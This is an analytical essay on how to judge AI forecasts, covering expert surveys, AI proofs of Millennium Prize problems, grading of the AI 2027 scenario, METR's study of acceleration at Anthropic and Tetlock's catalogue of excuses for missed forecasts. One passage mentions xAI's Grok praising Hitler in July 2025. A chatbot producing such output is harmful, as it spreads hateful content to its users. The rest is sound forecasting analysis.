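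Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But if something predicted to take six months takes 18, the prediction is off by a year, which is a large error for such a short forecast. Todd also chose that range after seeing the results. His argument would be more convincing if he applied the range to those leaders' current predictions.

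### Mathematics

The worst misses have been in mathematics. In 2023 AI researchers thought AI would take 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, according to VentureBeat. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven since 2000. Todd reports that a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054, about four years later than the 2023 forecast. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs that appear to settle two of the seven problems and part of a third.

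OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's system produced a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The proof depends on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently" settled in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026).

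Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues then found that the Lean code and the written paper don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. But outsiders can't fully check it until the two researchers release a missing file of numerical data, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

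The case for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, is stronger. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean confirms only that the statement at the top of the file has been proved, so somebody has to check that this statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day, after running several independent checking programs. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

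Nobody, including Alpöge, yet understands the whole argument. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said the institute would follow the "struggle" to reach a rigorous human understanding. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules predate AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

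OpenAI also announced a partial solution to the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the company's proof that the theory is mathematically sound. The committee published the Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains unsolved, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

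Whether a forecast about these problems is right depends on its wording. "An AI will win a Millennium Prize by 2027" is almost certainly false, because the institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. "An AI will solve one without human help" is harder to judge for the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. Navier–Stokes is a better test of that forecast, because about 10,000 AI agents worked on OpenAI's proof. However, Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on his and Alpöge's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

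If the researchers' question was simply when AI would solve such a problem, the answer is very probably 2026. That doesn't strictly refute a median of 2054. A researcher with that median thinks the problem is as likely to fall before 2054 as after it, and 2026 is before it. To find out how badly she did, we need to know how much probability she put on the first two years, which depends on the shape of her forecast:

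- If she thought every year had the same chance, an even chance over 30 years means about 2.3 per cent a year, or 4.5 per cent over the first two.
- If she put her probability in a bell curve around 2054 with a standard deviation of ten years, she gave only about 0.3 per cent to anything as early as November 2026.

With a 1 per cent threshold for refutation, the event refutes the bell curve but not the steady forecast. Even the steady forecast does badly against a rival who gave the event a 40 per cent chance, which is about nine times as high. A forecaster who wants people to be able to judge her should therefore also publish the date by which she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Medians are easier to test across many forecasts, because about half of the milestones should arrive before their median dates.

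The researchers may not have thought very hard about the dates. In the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable only by 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Answers that vary this much with the wording are weak evidence of what the researchers would have said after a week's work on the question.

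Todd also gave the mathematical breakthrough only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and coming up with new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". If Marcus meant that the chance was close to zero, this is a serious mark against his judgement, much more so than Todd's 7 per cent is against Todd's. Marcus could still argue that Schmidt's reasons were poor. Schmidt's success is also only one forecast, so it shows as little about his general reliability as Simon's missed date did about Simon's.

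### When many misses are one miss

AI beat forecasts on one benchmark after another, but each new missed forecast is weaker evidence against the forecasters than the one before. If AI progresses faster than a forecaster expects, her forecasts for mathematics, programming and computer use will probably all be too low. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability.

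Suppose a forecaster gives AI systems a 20 per cent chance of beating a certain score on each of ten benchmarks, and they succeed on eight. If the ten outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see eight or more successes only about once in 13,000 attempts, so the result would be strong evidence that she is poorly calibrated. If all ten depended entirely on a single rate of progress, they would succeed or fail together. She would then see all ten succeed one time in five, and such a result would be only weak evidence against her.

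The truth lies somewhere between the two. If every pair among *n* errors has a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average error is as informative as this many independent ones:

> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten errors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. A thousand would be worth barely two.

The correlation makes a big difference to the persuasion tournament's results. On each of the four AI questions, the experts gave what happened about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But multiplying them assumes that a superforecaster who saw AI beat her forecast on MATH would learn nothing about MMLU. If the four questions mostly tested one belief about the speed of progress, the fair figure could be as low as 3 or 4 to 1.

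Todd's account of his own misses supports this reading. He attributes them partly to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and AI progress followed the fast one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark as a small step, when it can reflect as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. Each mistake affected several forecasts at once, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected both mistakes.

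Many of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 explicitly depend on a single one. She predicted that Epoch AI's capability index, which combines 37 benchmarks, would be 169, and said that her forecast for any benchmark still far from its maximum was whatever that value implied. If her index forecast is wrong, many of the benchmark forecasts will be too, and it would be unfair to count them all against her as separate errors.

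Her other forecasts for 2026 guard against the problem better. She listed five tasks that AI could probably do by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five that it probably couldn't, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She was about 80 per cent confident of each. If progress is unexpectedly fast, she should do well on the first list and badly on the second, and if it is slow, the reverse. A critic can then tell whether she misjudged the pace or is a poor forecaster. The second list included writing a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish, and that forecast already looks wrong.

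Benchmarks in a single year share one rate of progress, so a forecaster who misjudges that rate can miss on many of them at once. Missing in the same direction year after year is harder to excuse, because each year brings new evidence about the rate and another chance to adjust. Steinhardt's forecasters were too low on mathematics in 2022, the tournament's participants were too low by 2025, and most of the LEAP panel was too low on time horizons in 2026. These were mostly different people, so the pattern doesn't show that any one forecaster failed to learn, but it gives the next panel good reason to check whether it is making the same mistake. If progress slows sharply in 2027, many optimists' forecasts will fail together, and sceptics should not count each one as a separate refutation.

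### Trusting accurate forecasters about the distant future

The people who forecast next year's benchmarks best may not be the best guides to 2050. In the persuasion tournament, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast about as well as people who expected it later.

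These results are weak evidence that no connection exists. The most accurate groups in the tournament were only slightly more accurate than the least accurate ones, so comparing their beliefs can't show much about what good forecasters believe. Many of the tournament's questions also had nothing to do with AI.

The connection is also likely to be loose, because two people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who expects it to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about whether benchmark scores are a good guide to progress towards machines that can do everyone's work, so next year's scores won't show which of them is right. Forecasts of revenue or of how much AI speeds up research would test that disagreement better, because they concern AI's effects outside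 benchmarks.

The answers to the tournament's next questions are due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. If he does say so, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour, and if he doesn't, it will be only about 1.09 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour.

Until then, a good short-term record is a reason to trust a forecaster about a distant event only to the extent that her forecast of it depends on what she got right. If she expects AGI in 2035 because she thinks benchmark progress will continue at its present pace, two more years of accurate benchmark forecasts support her view of the pace, but not the rest of her argument.

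## Partly wrong scenarios and trends, with AI 2027 as the case

A scenario is a forecast told as a story, in which many claims follow from one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, pass human level around the middle of the year, and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model, and the US government starts treating AI companies rather like defence contractors.

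Gary Marcus dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The scenario has the form of fiction, but it contains many dates and figures that anyone can compare with what happened.

### Judging a story by its parts

Suppose a scenario makes 20 independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, and with 50 such claims it is about 0.5 per cent. Claims in a good scenario depend on each other, which usually raises this chance, but the whole scenario cannot be more probable than its least probable claim.

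A long scenario is almost certain to be wrong in some detail, and so false as a whole, and it is published with that understanding. One wrong detail strictly refutes the scenario but shows very little about the ideas behind it, and one striking success shows just as little. It is more useful to judge each claim separately, then ask whether events came in the predicted order and how fast they came.

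Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was right about some events but dated them much too late. In 2021 he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, and AI to beat people at the negotiating game Diplomacy in 2025. Both things happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which Alexander says failed to appear.

The order of events in AI 2027 matters because each stage is supposed to cause the next. In the scenario, AI automates programming, which speeds up research, which produces AI that can take over the research. If AI had become good at choosing research questions while it was still bad at programming, the scenario's explanation would be wrong even if superintelligence arrived on time. So far the order looks right, since AI has helped more with coding than with other parts of research.

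The stated method for checking AI 2027 focuses mainly on pace. It is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then move the remaining dates according to how fast events are moving. This assumes the world is following the scenario's path at a different speed. If some things run ahead of the scenario and others fall behind, the average speed may not help much in predicting when the later stages will arrive.

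### The most likely year and the median

The 2027 in the title was the authors' mode, the single year in which they thought AGI most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 50 per cent thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. If a newspaper printed her mode one year and her median the next, her forecast would seem to have moved more than two years later, although she had not changed it.

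In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, HotNews.ro repeated a story from *The Guardian* reporting that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that the new date for superintelligence was 2034. In Japan, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) put the delay at about four years and gave May 2031 as the representative date for a system that automates coding.

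In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected that newspapers had compared the old mode with a different kind of figure, the date the new model gives when every parameter is set to its median. That date isn't necessarily the model's median forecast. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. With both stages at their median of two years, the project takes four years. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is seven years.

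Several newspapers also attributed the new dates to Kokotajlo, although the default settings on the model's website were his colleague Eli Lifland's. They should have compared each man's old median with his new one. The table gives these medians for AGI, which the authors define as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually everything.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
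|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The newspapers were right that both men now expected AGI later, and "about four years" is close for Lifland. The newspapers exaggerated the delay more for automated coding. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was already 2030 when AI 2027 came out, and in February 2026 he still expected full coding automation in the early 2030s.

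It is wrong to say that the authors were confident of AGI in 2027, since neither of these two forecasters gave it even a 50 per cent chance by then. But they deserve some of the blame for the misunderstanding. They concede that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and calling a scenario "AI 2027" makes it easy to treat 2027 as the prediction.

The shift to dates a few years later also looks smaller beside their older views, because both had previously moved their dates earlier by decades. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. Lifland infers from one of Kokotajlo's Metaculus answers that Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018. By the end of 2022, it had fallen to 2027.

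### Grading the first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the group's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, 2 means that it was twice as fast, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

The valuation of the leading company is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, two months later, but OpenAI reached it in October, after six months. The increase therefore happened at about a third of the predicted pace.

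| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | Original trajectory | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
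| The same, with an error in the graph corrected | Central trajectory from the model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

On SWE-bench, AI made only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points of progress, about a fifth. Even at the end of the year, the best score was about 81 per cent, so the prediction for mid-2025 is refuted. Revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario. The forecasters consider revenue a decent indicator of AI's real-world value, though it also depends on prices and what customers expect from the next model.

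For time horizons, the grade depends on which version of the forecast one uses. The graph published in 2025 contained an error that made progress look faster than the underlying model implied. A critic judging the published forecast should use 0.66, the grade for the line that readers saw. The grade of 1.04 is fairer to the model, which may still be useful if only the graph was drawn wrong.

"Uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of improving AI software, also lagged behind the forecast in AI 2027. The scenario had overestimated how much AI was already helping at the start of 2025, so its authors' revised estimate for the end of the year was close to their original one for the beginning. This error about the present is easy to overlook when people argue about forecasts. METR has since run a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks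 when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was a twofold speed-up on coding. That isn't a twofold speed-up of research, which also needs computing power for experiments.

The authors estimated that overall progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. They averaged the results within each category of prediction, then combined the categories. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule, so that subject would have had nearly half the weight.

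Suppose, for example, that seven predictions about computing are exactly on pace, and four predictions in each of two other categories are at half pace. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73 per cent, while the average over categories is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 67 per cent. The AI 2027 team preferred the second method because they were mainly unsure what AI would be able to do with a given amount of computing, and they could measure that more directly. This is reasonable, and they can't have chosen the method to flatter themselves, because it gave their scenario the lower grade.

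The choice substantially changes the dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace gives new dates for the same events.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
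| 90% | March 2027 | May 2028 |

The authors thought even the first row was a little early, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. After adjusting for this, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They also graded the scenario's qualitative predictions and considered most of them on pace. They had wrongly put their fictional leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals; they judged the real gap between the top American companies to be two months at most. They were right that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations, fail unpredictably in practice, and at first struggle to find many users outside programming. They had also expected an end to chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They list "MechaHitler", a July 2025 episode in which xAI's Grok praised Hitler, as a possible counterexample. It is unclear whether it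 counts, because they had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompt, and users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour.

Forecasters shouldn't be the only judges of claims like these. One reader objected that AI 2027 didn't specify how often a model must change for its updates to count as "frequent", and gave the forecasters a B or B minus, lower than the grade they gave themselves. The forecasters admit that some of their successes were easy, such as their account of how companies train chatbots, which was already true when they published it.

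### The dates move back

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his co-authors use the term for AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the change, one of which is that new models had kept to the faster trend in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo therefore reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the time for ten doublings from 55 months to 40.

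He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may well be justified, but he could not have derived it from any measurement, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to replacing an engineer.

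The forecasters raised their estimate of the overall pace to 75 per cent in July and to between 70 and 90 per cent in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also acknowledged that time horizons were a poor basis for predicting an automated coder. The forecasters added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other, which they preferred, on how much AI speeds up engineers. For the second, they subtract 1 from the speed-up so that no help counts as zero, calculate how quickly the result doubles, and extend the trend. Their dates moved only slightly earlier.

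AI 2027 forecast that the leading company's revenue would reach $55 billion a year in 2026, and by July that looked roughly on track. Todd reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had together passed $100 billion a year, so the larger of the two must have had more than $50 billion.

### METR at Anthropic

The biggest change came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and looked at benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and surveys.

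The estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before rests mainly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

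Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR considered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration did not happen. Its models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also warned, according to Infobae, that the index might exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

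Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations", so publishing it might not have ended the argument. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

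That criticism has some force, but METR did publish conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's findings are therefore much better evidence than a company's own announcement. They provide stronger support for the claim that Anthropic's progress sped up than for any particular figure.

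### "2027 after all"

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project announced that an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" that year, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

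According to one calculation based on METR's estimates, AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

The scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 is AI's speed-up of software research, while the figure of 1.7 is for overall AI progress. Suppose half of AI progress comes from better software and half from more computing power, and AI speeds up only the software. A software speed-up of 1.9 then makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast, and making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would take a software speed-up of 2.4.

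Lifland and his colleagues checked their forecast with several methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. They also ran their main model and kept only the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. These results agree reasonably well, but the methods aren't independent, because most rely on information from one company and several assume that a recent trend in that information will continue.

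Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of the forecasters' model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. They concluded that the model was wrong, but it is also possible that METR's estimate was too high. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80 per cent of the time if it was real and 10 per cent of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises a probability of 4 per cent to only 25 per cent. Someone who trusted the old model would still think the true speed-up was probably smaller, though someone with good reasons to distrust the model, or with other evidence of rapid progress, could reasonably assign a higher probability.

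Keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate meant treating that estimate as certain. If the true acceleration was 1.4 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI made progress only 1.3 times as fast. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so 1.3 would hardly have surprised him. It would also put Anthropic well short of the speed the new forecast depends on.

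Others changed their views less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, though "not so far under". He thought some people were overreacting, and that much of the evidence should have changed their minds before METR reported.

### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Data on what AI does in ordinary work give a very different picture. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that both METR's chart and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are badly misleading about AI's abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures on how often its AI completed real research tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period, and in November OpenAI extended its figures and changed its method.

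Naam estimates that the time horizon on these tasks, at 80 per cent success, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company reported because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI used. This adjustment weakens his own case, but its exact size is a matter of judgement.

He compares these results with the time horizons expected from the same companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR tested, the horizon doubled with roughly every five extra points. The expected horizon is about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the real one, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer. The original AI 2027 forecast is more than 100 times too long.

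Some of this gap was predictable. METR bases task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and someone who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks to 3.3 times at OpenAI and 4.1 times at Google. At four months per doubling, AI would close those gaps in seven or eight months. Naam acknowledges that METR knew about the problem and that AI 2027 had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work.

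A constant gap between benchmark and real-world horizons would delay the forecasts without undermining the trend. Naam's more serious point is that the gap may be growing. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasters' charts would suggest. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months on benchmarks and every eight months on real tasks. A 33-fold gap would grow to about 93-fold within a year, and no fixed correction would convert benchmark horizons into real-world ones.

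The slow growth may have reasons other than slow AI progress. As AI improves, researchers may give it harder or vaguer tasks that would still take a person 16 minutes, so its success rate could stay flat even as it got better. Four months is also a short period, and OpenAI changed its method for the later figures. Giving successive models the same sample of real tasks would show whether the models or the tasks had changed.

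Naam also doubts how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. He says that, on the public record, the company was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that computing power for training had not grown faster than before, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. If that spending explains more of the increase than METR thought, the figure of 1.7 is too high.

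### What Naam's figures count against

Naam allows that METR's charts "may be narrowly correct" about success on a particular benchmark. He does not refute the benchmark trend, and he doesn't really claim to. AI can have a time horizon of many hours on clean, checkable tasks but only minutes on messy ones.

He makes a much stronger case against treating the benchmark as a measure of real work. Anyone who says that AI can do a day's research unaided because its time horizon is eight hours has to explain why it fails so often on 20-minute tasks at OpenAI. Even the factor of ten doesn't make the figure reliable enough for this use. Second Thoughts raised a related objection when METR first published its trend, warning that people were misreading it as a forecast of AGI.

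AI with these short horizons could still save researchers a lot of time. Suppose an engineer divides an eight-hour day into 30 tasks of 16 minutes, and AI completes 24 of them correctly. If she spends two minutes checking each task and redoes the six failures herself, she finishes in 156 minutes, about three times as fast as without AI. Real work rarely divides so neatly, and checking can take longer than two minutes. But METR found that Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant, so AI could have sped up the company's progress a good deal even if it needed help every quarter of an hour.

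The verdict on AI 2027 depends on which forecast one takes. The original chart showed AI completing months-long tasks by late 2026, on a scale like METR's. Naam cites an estimate by Todd that the best models can now manage 30 to 40 hours on that scale. If this is about right, the original chart was too fast even on the benchmark, and refuting it doesn't require OpenAI's data. The corrected trajectory reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. AI looks likely to fall short of that, although it was on pace a year earlier.

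The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is harder to test this way. In April, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need a horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours, on METR's scale. Even if an expert would need only a tenth of that time, 200 hours is 750 times the real-world horizon of 16 minutes. To reach 200 hours by the end of 2027, AI would need to double its real-world horizon nine or ten times, or about once every six weeks, which is far faster than any trend in METR's data.

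However, Lifland and his colleagues no longer rely mainly on time horizons, so they can reject that calculation without contradicting themselves. They would have to argue that the speed-up of research is a better guide than the length of tasks AI can do alone. This is plausible while people still do part of the work, but much less plausible for a system that is supposed to replace them. Naam's figures are therefore substantial evidence against the 2027 forecast, though they can't refute it before its date.

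A single figure for the pace of AI progress relative to AI 2027 can mislead. The forecasters estimate that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario, while the length of real tasks AI can complete is far behind. An average would not describe either one accurately, and the scenario's next stage depends on both.

Anthropic made the fastest progress, but the shortest time horizons come from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress. If its unreleased models also manage only 15-minute tasks at 80 per cent success, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be very hard to believe. But OpenAI's and Google's figures would be a poor guide to what the leading company can do if Anthropic's models can reliably complete several days' work.

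## Changing a claim after a missed forecast

People whose forecasts fail often change the date, the wording or the standard for success, and seldom abandon the ideas behind the forecasts. Optimists and sceptics both revise their claims this way, sometimes for good reasons.

### Seven defences

In a 2005 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock catalogued what experts say after a missed forecast. Over almost 20 years, he had asked 284 experts on politics and economics about the future of particular countries. A typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. They usually had to divide their probability among three outcomes, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and they gave him more than 80,000 probabilities. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, they barely did better than someone who gave each outcome 33 per cent, though they beat a group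 of Berkeley undergraduates.

Tetlock also tested whether experts changed their minds when their forecasts failed, which CXO Advisory's summary of the book describes as honouring their "reputational bets". Before some of the events, he asked experts how likely each outcome was if their own theory was right, and how likely it was if a rival theory was right. He then used Bayes's rule to calculate how far the result should change their minds. Experts whose forecasts failed usually changed their minds less than their earlier answers required, and they defended themselves in seven ways.

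| Defence | An AI forecaster's version | When it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions failed | "I assumed there would be no pause" | She stated the condition beforehand |
| An outside shock | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | The shock was big enough to cause the miss, and her theory gave no reason to expect it |
| It almost happened | "The model was one mark short" | She discounts her own narrow successes too |
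| Only the timing was off | "It will come in 2029 instead" | The event is measurably closer than before, and she accepts the new date as a test |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Research is too uncertain" | Her original probabilities were already cautious |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn too early than too late" | She is defending her advice rather than her probability |
| Something improbable happened | "I said 90 per cent, and the other 10 came up" | Her record contains about as many surprises as her numbers imply |

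A forecast is void if its stated conditions fail, but no forecaster can list everything that might interfere. A war that stopped the world's main chip factories would excuse a missed forecast about training runs even if the forecaster had never mentioned war. An electricity shortage would be a poor excuse, because anyone who expects much bigger data centres should have thought about how to power them.

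The claim that something almost happened is harder to assess. Some of Tetlock's experts had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union, and they pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 might have succeeded. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested such claims in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They took forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would change, and scored them after 25 years, first against what had happened and then as if various near misses had happened.

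Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted which countries would get nuclear weapons more accurately than non-specialists did, and would still have done so if Iran had got them. Independence for Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan would have made the border forecasts slightly less accurate, and specialists would still have had no clear advantage. A nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have made the proliferation specialists' war forecasts less accurate than the non-specialists', because the specialists had thought war less likely. The specialists' Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.85 against the non-specialists' 0.73, instead of the actual 0.01 against 0.06.

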